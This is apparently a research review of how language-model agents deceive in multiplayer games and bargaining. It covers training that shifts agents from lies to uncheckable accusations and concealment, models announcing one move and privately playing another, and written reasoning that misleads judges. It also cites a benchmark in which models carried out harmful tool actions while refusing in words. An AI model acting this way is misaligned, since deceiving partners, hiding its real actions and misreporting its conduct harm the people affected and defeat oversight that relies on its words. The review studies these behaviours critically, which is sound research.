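The social-rules score was almost always 0, its best value, because the judge did not count deception within a game as breaking a rule. That is reasonable for Liar's Dice, where players expect one another to bluff. But a designer can't rely on this score to discourage deception in a game, because adding it to a reward doesn't change which behaviour training reinforces if every player gets a 0.

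Even when rules compute the result, the designer must decide what to count. In SocialGym's bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half the tokens, while GPT-4o refused 78% of them. Accepting such an offer makes sense if the goal is to gain tokens, but not if it is to finish ahead. A similar conflict occurs in Sheriff of Nottingham, where merchants can bribe a sheriff not to inspect their bags. A bribe earned the sheriff 3.96 gold on average, compared with 3.16 for an inspection, but a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff. Neither training on absolute payoff nor training on rank would teach fairness here, and the two would teach different behaviour.

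### Training on wins and losses

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their main agent, Qwen3-4B, on three of the hidden-role games without using a judge. The agent first learned to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to whether its team won or lost, with a small penalty for replies in the wrong format. The agent held one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other team.

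The agent's win rate against Gemma on the training games rose from 33% before any training to 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 updates. On three games it hadn't trained on, the win rate rose from 39% to 40% and then 54%. The 54% is somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the best result on those games. A second run of the same recipe had fallen back to 38% at 180 updates. When the main run continued to 240 updates, its win rate rose to 86% on the training games but fell to 45% on the other three.

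Training also changed how the agent deceived people. To measure this, He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the agent's speeches. They also tested the agent on AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
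|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden player accuses someone it knows is innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Hidden player states a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| AI-LieDar: outright falsehood | 62 | 47 | 40 | 31 |
| AI-LieDar: concealment or equivocation | 22 | 27 | 39 | 45 |
| AI-LieDar: truthful answer | 16 | 26 | 21 | 24 |

The agent moved from claims that others could refute to claims that they couldn't. "Robert's push for himself looks suspicious" serves the same purpose as a lie about a vote, but nobody can check it against the record. A bargaining agent that pleads need is also making an uncheckable claim. Here the pressure to make such claims came from the other players, so taking the judge out of training doesn't remove the incentive. However, the rules of these games reward deception, and the effect might not appear in a game where players have less to hide.

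He and colleagues also scored the trained agents on the SOTOPIA dimensions. Goal and relationship scores rose, and social rules stayed at 0 for every model. But hidden players were also framing innocent people more often. A designer who looked only at the scores would miss this and conclude that the agents had become more successful and sociable while still following social rules. The higher relationship scores may well have come from players on the other side, who learned to share information and coordinate their votes.

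The judges' believability scores did fall, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, mostly because the agents had started to copy one another's speeches. In one game of Werewolves, the villagers won even though one of them, Shirley, repeated a teammate's speech word for word, including its complaint that two players wanted Shirley targeted.

Some of what the agents learned worked only against Gemma, their training opponent. The majority side, which has to find the hidden players, improved its win rate from 41% to 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the agents had not trained against. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen. The hidden side had apparently learned deceptive tactics that worked on Gemma in particular, much as an agent trained on one judge's scores might adapt to that judge.

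Because the reward was all or nothing, these experiments can't show how an agent would divide a sum. An agent rewarded only for winning or for its own payoff also has no reason to be considerate unless that helps it, and agents trained on payoff alone can become very greedy.

### Penalising deception by its effect

A judge that looks for false statements would give the agents in the AI-LieDar dialogues credit for lying less, even though they mostly switched to concealing information. Abdulhai and colleagues trained their house-selling agent with a measure better suited to this problem, since it also penalizes true but misleading remarks that make the buyer's beliefs less accurate.

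Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception. The dialogues covered house sales, nutrition advice, charity appeals and DealOrNoDeal, the task in which Kwon and colleagues trained push-over and competitive negotiators. The belief measure had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

Imitation reduced deception less than reinforcement learning did, but it barely lowered the selling score. A model that imitated a filtered set of dialogues scored 0.25 for deception and 0.52 for selling. Asking for honesty in the prompt did not reliably reduce deception. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.67 for deception by default and 0.75 when told to be truthful. All these scores varied a lot between conversations.

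The measure adds up errors over all the features of the house, so true statements can offset lies. Suppose a house has five features, and the buyer starts out undecided about each, with a belief of 0.5. The total error is 2.5. If the seller tells the truth about three features and lies about two, and the buyer believes everything, the error falls to 2. The seller gets a good score, even if the two lies are about the roof and the foundations. Weighting each feature by how much it matters to the buyer would help.

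Dividing by the number of messages creates another loophole, because an agent could lower its penalty by prolonging the conversation. A seller who adds 2 points of error scores 0.5 over four messages but 0.25 over eight. Abdulhai and colleagues don't report that their agents did this.

A language model also estimates the buyer's beliefs, so an agent might learn to mislead real buyers in ways the model doesn't detect. DealOrNoDeal would allow a more reliable check because its points don't depend on anyone's estimate, but Abdulhai and colleagues trained agents only on the house sale.

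## How often language models announce one move and play another

In the constructed example, an agent that started out fair and silent had to change both its words and its moves before its reward rose. A language model that announces one move and plays another starts much closer to the exploit, because training only has to reinforce what it already does. Several experiments have measured how often models do this without being trained on the game.

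### Six games with public announcements

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six one-round games for three to five players. In each game, all the players publicly announce a move, then choose their real moves privately and at the same time. The announcements don't bind the players or directly affect their payoffs.

| Game | Each player's choice | The conflict |
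|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | volunteer or not | volunteers get 0 and the others get 1, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers |
| Diner's Dilemma | cheap or expensive dish | the diners split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | go or stay at home | the bar is fun only if fewer than half of the players go |
| Tragedy of the Commons | catch 0 to 5 fish | everyone gets nothing if the group catches more than 3 fish per player |
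| Public Goods | contribute 0 to 5 tokens | the pool grows by half and everyone shares it equally |
| Weakest Link | effort from 0 to 5 | effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward |

Shi and colleagues tested each model separately rather than having the models play against one another. Each model received the rules, an instruction to maximise its payout, its own announcement and a summary of the other players' announcements. The researchers asked each model five times for every distinct combination of announcements and counted only its most common answer.

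On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. This rate does not by itself show a habit of deception, because a model whose moves were unrelated to its announcements would have deviated even more often. Each possible announcement came up equally often, so such a model would match its announcement by chance in half of the scenarios with two moves and a sixth of those with six. Over the six games it would deviate 66.7% of the time, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The average model's rate was ten points lower, so its announcement had some influence on its move, though not much.

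| Model | Deviation, all games | Deviation, Public Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% |

In Public Goods, every deviation was a contribution smaller than the announced one. A model with a deviation rate of 83% gave less than it had announced in practically every scenario where it had announced giving anything. Qwen3-30B never did this, but it may have been less capable rather than more honest. In Weakest Link, Qwen3-30B kept to its announcement almost every time, even when a different effort level would have helped it and harmed nobody.

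### Four kinds of deviation

Shi and colleagues sort deviations by their effect on the player's own payoff and on the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, three diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If all three announce the cheap dish and keep their word, the bill is 6, so each pays 2 and ends up with 3 points. If one of them orders the expensive dish instead, the bill rises to 12 and each pays 4. The diner who switched ends up with 6 points, and the other two get 1 each. This is a selfish deviation because it helps the player and harms the group.

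Suppose instead that the same diner announces the expensive dish and then orders the cheap one. Its payoff falls from 6 to 3, but the bill falls from 12 to 6, so the deviation is altruistic. Only these two kinds of deviation are possible in the Diner's Dilemma, because whatever is better for the diner always raises the bill.

The fishing game allows the other kinds of deviation. Three fishermen can catch 9 fish between them before the lake collapses. If one has announced 2 and the other two have announced 4 each, the lake will collapse and all three will get nothing. If the first fisherman catches only 1 instead, the lake survives and all three keep their fish, so the deviation is win-win. But if all three have announced 3 and one catches 4, the lake collapses and everyone, including him, gets nothing, which Shi and colleagues call sabotaging.

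| Kind | Player's own payoff | Group | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | no worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | doesn't rise | better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | doesn't rise | no better off | 19.3% |

Models with the same deviation rate can behave in opposite ways. In the Diner's Dilemma with three diners, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 both deviated in three of the six scenarios. GPT-5 switched to the expensive dish each time, and DeepSeek switched to the cheap one.

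Win-win deviations can still do harm, because the category assumes that everyone else keeps their word. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, if two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can back out and gain a point without anyone else losing any. If both do, nobody volunteers and everyone loses 5. Some sabotaging deviations probably come from similar gambles. Shi and colleagues note that a player who backs out of volunteering may hope that somebody else will step in.

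### What the models' reasoning mentions

The models also gave reasons for their moves. GPT-5.1 used a five-level scale of awareness to rate the reasons behind all 20,428 answers that contradicted an announcement.

| Level | What the reasoning contains | Share of deviating answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | the announcement, but not the departure from it | 4.3% |
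| 3 | the departure, in neutral terms such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | words such as "lie", "betray" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | strategy, such as the fact that the move is private or that others may deviate too | 11.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking happens without any stated awareness of it. How strongly the data support this depends on the threshold for awareness. Just under half of the answers ignored the announcement completely, and only GPT-5-mini (83%), GPT-5-nano (81%) and Qwen3-30B (59%) did so in a majority of answers. The share was 19% for Qwen3-235B and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only about one answer in six reached level 4 or 5, so explicit talk of betrayal or strategy was uncommon.

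The ratings have some weaknesses. The models were told to give "brief reasoning", so a model that left out the announcement may just have been keeping its answer short. Some companies also filter the reasoning that their models show to users. A single judge did all the rating, and could rate only what the models wrote, not what they computed without writing it down.

An agent's written reasoning would often mislead a judge that reads it for signs of bad intent. In one fishing scenario, GPT-5-nano announced 1 fish and then caught 5. It explained, correctly, that the lake could sustain that catch, but didn't mention its announcement. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced 2 fish and caught none because it didn't trust the other players' figures. Claude's answer got the highest rating for strategic awareness and GPT-5-nano's got the lowest. A judge that treated strategic awareness as a warning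 sign would flag Claude, which gave up its catch, and pass GPT-5-nano, which took five times what it had announced.

A model can even break a promise that it endorses in its own reasoning. Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch 0 fish, then wrote that catching more "would violate my promise" and that 0 was therefore the best choice. Its recorded move was 5. This may have been a mistake rather than deliberate deception, but a judge that read only the explanation would have given it full marks.

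Models also say one thing and do another when they use software tools. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call in a test of harmful requests. In 8.57% of them, the model carried out the harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. For Llama-4-Scout, the figure was 50%. Anyone who checked only the text could have counted these cases as refusals.

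This is easy to fix in a game, because a program can compare the announcement with the move. But a judge that rewards consistency doesn't necessarily reward fairness. It would mark down the diner who announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and give full marks to an agent that announced the expensive dish and then ordered it, raising everyone else's bill.

### Promises the models had not made

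One objection to these results is that the models never made the promises they broke. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements and told each model that it had made them. Many were announcements no sensible player would make. In Weakest Link, for example, a model might be told that it had announced an effort of 5 while another player had announced 0. If it kept its word, it would lose 10 points and nobody would gain anything, yet reducing its effort counts as breaking a promise. Such scenarios count as much as realistic ones, so the 56.6% depends on the list of scenarios as well as on the models.

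Shi and colleagues give two reasons for assigning announcements to the models. The first is that every model then has the same opportunities, which separates the willingness to deviate from the skill of choosing what to announce. This is a good reason for the design. The second is that models which deviate from assigned commitments would probably deviate from their own. That doesn't follow, because a model that writes its own announcement can announce the move it already intends to make. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, found that a model making its own announcements could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another.

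Agents may keep their stated commitments much more often when they have nothing to win by breaking them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports a test in which agents first stated how firmly they would comply with their instructions and then faced pressure to violate them. A judge rated every statement as a strong commitment, so its ratings could not distinguish the agents that later complied from those that didn't. The agents broke their commitments in 2.9% of runs for Gemma, 5.5% for DeepSeek and 6.2% for GLM. These rates are far below those in the games, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

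### Models that write their own messages

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had a model choose between A and B and then write a free-form message to the other player, who chose next. The instructions did not suggest lying. Human raters and a language model labelled the move claimed in each message, so Taylor and Bergen could count how often the claim was false. They ran every condition 144 times on each of 18 models.

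The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A model that truthfully announces its choice loses if the other player acts on the announcement. Taylor and Bergen compared this game with four variations in which lying should be less useful or less acceptable.

| Change from the main game | Models, out of 18, that misstated their move significantly less |
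|---|---|
| All payoffs set to zero | 11 |
| The other player chooses before the message arrives | 11 |
| A reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 |
| A stag hunt, where both players can do well together | 4 |

All 18 models misstated their move at least sometimes. The best evidence that this wasn't just carelessness is that 11 models sent fewer false messages when the other player had already chosen and a false message was useless. The evidence on payoffs is weaker, because their effect remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only four models.

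The reminder about lying stopped all of GPT-4 Turbo's false messages, but Llama 3 70B kept sending them at a fairly high rate. Ten models showed no significant drop, though some of them may have sent few false messages to begin with. Still, a designer can't rely on one sentence in a prompt to keep an agent honest. Abdulhai and colleagues found the same with their house sellers.

In the stag hunt, models announced the cooperative move and then played the safe one in 244 trials, and announced the safe move but played the cooperative one in 66. Aumann's argument that "I plan to hunt stag" is a worthless message rests on the first pattern. A prosocial judge faces a similar problem, because an agent can invite cooperation and then make the move that protects itself.

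Models that did better on two reasoning tests also responded more to the incentives, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 in the statistically significant comparisons. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small sent more false messages in Matching Pennies than the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions also had more training, so this doesn't show that reasoning causes deception. Reasoning models wrote longer reasoning before false messages, but a search for words such as "mislead" and "trick" gave mixed results. Those mixed results are further evidence that a judge can't find deceptive moves by looking for deceptive vocabulary.

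Matching Pennies is an unusually hard test of honesty because the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Models were told to earn points but not what the other player knew. When Taylor and Bergen gave Llama 3 70B this information, it sent false messages significantly less often. These games are also limited as evidence about justifications. *Four Bridges* (2026) points out that the only thing hidden in the announcement games is what each player will do. An agent that pleads need in a bargaining game is making a claim about its circumstances, and neither experiment tested such claims.

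### Messages in repeated games

Results from repeated games are more encouraging. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small models in four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, messages made cooperation much more common.

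| Outcome of a round | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperate | 42% | 72% |
| One player defects on the other | 33% | 20% |
| Both players defect | 25% | 8% |

The average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round. One-sided defection became less common, which suggests that the language models did not use messages only to exploit each other.

Lorè and colleagues mainly studied whether players kept making the same move. Across all four games, players changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, play was significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing. It was less steady in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team interaction.

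Much of this improvement came from disrupting a pattern of constant switching. Without messages, 92% of Qwen players and 83% of Granite players switched moves in every round, even in a game where cooperating was always better. Almost any text might disrupt this pattern. When Lorè and colleagues replayed the same decisions with the partner's latest message in the prompt, Qwen's expected switching fell by 12.9 points compared with no message. Four unrelated sentences, including "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences worked about as well as the real message.

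Steady play also doesn't show that a player keeps its word, because one that promised to cooperate but defected in all ten rounds would count as perfectly steady. In the prisoner's dilemma with messages, players cooperated in 82% of their moves. If every message had promised cooperation, they would have broken 18% of their promises. The 18% is only a rough guide, because some messages may have announced defection.

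The result doesn't contradict *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, but it suggests that the high deviation rates there depend on the set-up. The small models wrote their own messages and had to face the same partner again, so a broken promise could hurt them later. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) also suggests that shared history matters. In its sustainability game, agents declared their intentions and sometimes lied about them without being told to. They lied more when the rules explicitly allowed it, but lying worked less well when other agents could see their past actions.

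### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four newer ones: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a short message if it did, and picked a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. Each then saw what the other had done and chose its next move.

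An apology sounds cooperative even though it doesn't promise cooperation, so a prosocial judge might well reward it. Claude apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral apologised after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, then went on to defect even when its opponent cooperated. So newer models still sometimes sound friendly while playing selfishly, although these results don't include a deviation rate to compare with the 56.6%.

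In a further experiment, a model that apologised could also take over part of the other player's penalty. After one player had defected on the other, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not when they came from Claude and Mistral. Compensation should make an apology more credible because the apologiser gives something up, but here the sacrifice was mostly nominal because the experiment ended after the next move and the transferred penalties didn't count towards any later result. Each model also faced only a copy of itself, so these games can't show whether one model's apology would persuade a different model to cooperate and leave it open to exploitation.

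## Cooperative language-model players against opponents that break their word

The one-round announcement games had no real partners who could lose anything, and in several other experiments models played copies of themselves. To see who gains and loses from broken promises, experimenters have to put different models in the same game and record each one's payoff.

Whether a language model keeps cooperating with a defector also matters for training, because an agent that learns to bargain often practises against another language model. If that partner keeps cooperating, selfish play earns much more, and the payoff part of the agent's reward conflicts more strongly with the judge's score.

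### How cooperative the players are

Early studies suggested that some language models were easy to exploit. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fontana and colleagues in which earlier models forgave more and retaliated less than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Their own tests gave different results for newer models. The tests used the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game (one player decides whether to invest, the other whether to share the returns) and the traveller's dilemma (two players gain by undercutting each other's price). When the models played each game only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time, though it did so only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

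The conditions explain much of this. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points, and a player who meets a partner only once has no selfish reason to cooperate in these games. The models may simply have understood the rules and followed the instruction. GPT-4o's cooperation wasn't always generous. In some cases it recognised that one move was better whatever the others did, but picked its move at random to "stay unpredictable".

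Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in ways that can make it in a player's interest to cooperate. In the table, 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The figures are averages over all four games and all pairings of models.

| Change to the game | All models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Same partner for several rounds | 0.59 | 0.50 |
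| New partner each round, whose past moves are visible | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| The same, plus the past moves of the partner's partners | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| A mediator that moves for any player who delegates to it | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| A binding contract with payments between players | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Repetition alone made a large difference, so the same models can be selfish in one setting and fairly cooperative in another. In the first row, GPT-4o earned less by cooperating than it would have if everyone had defected, while every other model earned slightly more.

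Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, also found that cooperation depended on the conditions. In their donation game, a donor can give up $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$, and the two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. Six of the eight models never donated, while GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. When recipients could post public messages about how donors had treated them, donation rates rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model, with Llama 4 Maverick rising from 0% to 94%.

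Public messages can make donating worthwhile even for a selfish player. A donor gives up $c$ now and becomes a recipient in the next round. If its new partner helps only players with a good record, the donation brings back $b$ one round later, which is worth $\gamma b$ after discounting. Donating therefore pays when

$$\gamma b \ge c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

The experiments mostly used $\gamma = 0.99$, which is high enough for donating to benefit a model if its partners reciprocate. A model that donates under these conditions isn't necessarily easy to exploit, because it may stop as soon as its partners do. GPT-4o mini is more likely to be easy to exploit, since it sometimes donated when it could expect nothing in return.

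### Plans, announcements and moves

Shi and colleagues put different models at the same table in *When Agents Lie*, using the same six games as in their one-round study. Five agents play ten rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. Each agent writes a private plan, which covers the move it intends to make, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their moves in turn, and each sees the earlier announcements.
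3. Each agent sees all the announcements and its own plan, then privately chooses its real move.
4. After seeing everyone's moves and payoffs, each agent rates the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. It sees these ratings when it plans the next round.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Shi and colleagues ran every combination of game and group 20 times.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups made up of a single model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were planned, meaning that the announcement already differed from the move in the agent's private plan.

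| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% (none to plan) | 25% (75%) |

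Both honesty and the share of broken promises that were planned varied from game to game. Shi and colleagues emphasise the games where over 90% of broken promises were planned. Their introduction includes GPT-5.2 in El Farol among these, but their detailed figures show that about a third were planned in that case.

These rates seem to conflict with the one-round study, where models deviated in 56.6% of scenarios and about half of the deviating answers didn't mention the announcement. The difference in method probably explains much of this. In the one-round games, the researchers assigned the announcements, so a model couldn't plan a false one. In the repeated games, the agent is asked separately during planning what it will do and what it will say, which may encourage it to consider giving different answers. The agent then sees its plan again before it moves.

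The two studies also measure different things. A plan to order one dish and announce another counts as planned deception even if the agent never uses a word such as "lie" or "betray". In games with six possible moves, the definition of a planned break is also ambiguous. If an agent plans to contribute 3 tokens, announces 5 and then contributes 1, the study's text excludes the case because the plan didn't predict the move, but the printed formula includes it.

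As in the one-round games, agents that broke their announcements at similar rates could behave in opposite ways. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each, the same as if they had never spoken. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each, almost the most that five players can each earn when they all earn the same amount.

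Honesty could also increase without any increase in cooperation. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. Over the same rounds, Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00, which is what players get when nobody contributes, to 6.07, so its agents had begun to contribute. GPT-5.2's average ended back near 5.00, so its agents had apparently learned to announce truthfully that they would give almost nothing.

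### One Llama at a table of five

The mixed groups give the clearest evidence of exploitation. With five diners, everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one gets −1.80, and the others get 3.20 each.

Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four agents running another model. It announced either first or last.

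| Other four agents | Llama announces | Llama's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | first | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | first | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | last | −0.10 | 2.67 |

The payoffs show how often Llama ordered the cheap dish. All five diners pay the same share of the bill, so payoffs within a round differ only because the expensive dish gives 5 more points of enjoyment. Dividing the payoff gap between two diners by 5 gives the difference in how often they chose the cheap dish. When Llama announced first, it ordered the cheap dish about 31 percentage points more often than the GPT-5.2 agents and 52 percentage points more often than the Claude agents. The payoff levels imply that the others ordered the expensive dish almost every time.

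Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. An agent that announces last hears all the other announcements first. If it believes them, the extra information only makes it easier to exploit.

This explanation fits the GPT-5.2 groups better than the Claude groups. When Llama announced first, the GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements and the Claude agents only 14%. Llama lost most to the Claude agents, which usually said they would order the expensive dish and then did. Announcing last made a clear difference only among the GPT-5.2 agents, where there were more false promises to believe.

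Shi and colleagues also report that Llama's order matched another agent's announcement 52% of the time in the GPT-5.2 groups and 55% in the Claude groups. If Llama had ignored the announcements and ordered each dish at the rates implied by the payoffs, the figures would have been roughly 39% and 49%. This suggests that Llama followed the announcements a little, and more so in the GPT-5.2 groups.

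But Llama rated the GPT-5.2 agents as untrustworthy. Its average rating of them stayed between 1.2 and 1.8, where 1 means that a player will definitely defect or lie. In the all-Llama groups, agents gave one another an average of 1.07 and still ordered the cheap dish nearly every time. Llama may be inclined to order the cheap dish whatever it thinks of its partners. But it often ordered the expensive dish in mixed groups, so its cooperation wasn't unconditional, though it didn't stop cooperating completely. It also went against about half of its own announcements.

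The same inclination let a single selfish agent exploit Llamas, gaining at their expense. One Claude agent that announced first among four Llamas earned 5.99, while the Llamas earned 1.95 each instead of the 2.99 they earned among themselves.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, both ordered the expensive dish, so neither could exploit the other and everyone earned about 2.00. Shi and colleagues report that the agents first promised to order the cheap dish, then began to announce their real orders, and their trust in one another rose to about 4 out of 5. The average rates of broken announcements suggest that this shift happened mainly when Claude was in the majority. The higher trust reflected more accurate announcements and did not improve anyone's payoff.

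One result was the opposite. When two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas earned 2.85 more on average. The study doesn't explain this reversal, and some of the data for groups with two minority agents look odd. In the fishing game, a lone GPT-5.2 agent among Llamas broke 62% of its announcements, while the Llamas broke 18% of theirs. When there were two GPT-5.2 agents, they broke 16% and the Llamas broke 92%. The labels for the two models may have been switched in some of these groups, so the reversal needs checking before anyone relies on it.

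### Where the losses were smaller

The Diner's Dilemma is unusually good for exploiters because each diner who switches to the cheap dish immediately saves every other diner 1.2 points. In most of the other games, cooperating gives defectors less. The table shows the lone Llama's payoff minus the others' average when Llama announced first.

| Game | Among GPT-5.2 agents | Among Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
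| Diner's Dilemma | −1.55 | −2.60 |
| El Farol Bar | +1.71 | +1.22 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | −0.11 | −0.67 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | −0.53 | −0.62 |
| Public Goods | −0.23 | −0.36 |
| Weakest Link | −0.38 | +0.16 |

The games have different payoff scales, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. Still, Llama didn't always come out behind.

A payoff gap also doesn't prove that one player exploited another. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in El Farol as minimal, but their appendix reports a gap of 8.51 points between one Claude agent and four Llama agents. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home and earned 0, while Claude went to an almost empty bar and usually earned 10. The Llama agents earned about the same when they played only with each other, so Claude's presence didn't lower their payoffs.

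To measure exploitation, an experimenter needs a comparison group. For a trained bargaining agent, that means recording its partner's earnings both before and after the agent's training.

### A player who always says "stag"

Because the diners could change both their words and their orders, it is hard to tell what Llama was responding to. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by using a scripted liar. The game is a four-player stag hunt with five rounds per trial. In each round, every player broadcasts one word and then hunts stag or hare. Players who hunt stag get 10 points each if all four do so, and nothing otherwise. A player who hunts hare always gets 3.

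The main groups consisted of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without a liar, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds. In the other condition, a program took over one randomly chosen player and always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare, so the group could not succeed. The other players still hunted stag in 50% of their choices.

That average includes the first round, when they had no reason to suspect anything.

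| Round | Stag choices by the other players, no liar | Stag choices by the other players, one liar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% |
| 4 | 86% | 27% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% |

Most choices changed after the first betrayal, but the models still cooperated with a liar about 38% of the time on average from the second round on.

El Mir and colleagues called a model defection-prone if, in more than half of its trials, it switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. Mixtral and DeepSeek were defection-prone, while Qwen and Llama were cooperation-persistent. The defection-prone models earned 2.42 points a round, and the cooperation-persistent models earned 0.45.

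With a liar in the group, hunting stag always pays 0 and hunting hare always pays 3, so these averages depend only on how often a player hunted hare. The persistent cooperators hunted hare in about 15% of rounds. The defection-prone models did so in about 81%, close to the 80% expected from a player that trusted the liar once and then hunted hare for the other four rounds.

The liar gets 3 points whatever the others choose. It harms the players who believe it, but gains nothing from their mistake and gives up the chance of 10 points. It isn't exploiting them by the definition used for the prisoner's dilemma. The results measure how vulnerable the cooperators are to false promises, not how much an opponent could earn by making them.

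A second kind of liar defected at random in half of the rounds. It earned 2.64 points a round, while the other players earned 2.37. El Mir and colleagues interpret this 11% difference as a gain from deception, but the margins of error are about 0.80 and 0.73, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The random liar would also have earned more by hunting hare every time.

The models' written reasoning suggests how some of them went wrong. In one trial, Mixtral noted in the second round that one player had said "stag" but hunted hare, and it switched to hare for the remaining rounds. In another, Qwen noted in the fifth round, after four failures, that one player had repeatedly hunted hare. But it took the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of "growing trust" and hunted stag again.

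GPT-4o's classification differed between smaller and larger groups. In groups of four, it was defection-prone in all 27 trials where El Mir and colleagues could classify it. In 12 of those trials, it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. But it switched permanently in only 5 of 11 trials with five players and 5 of 16 with six, so it counted as a persistent cooperator in those groups. The larger groups also contained different models, so group size may not be the cause.

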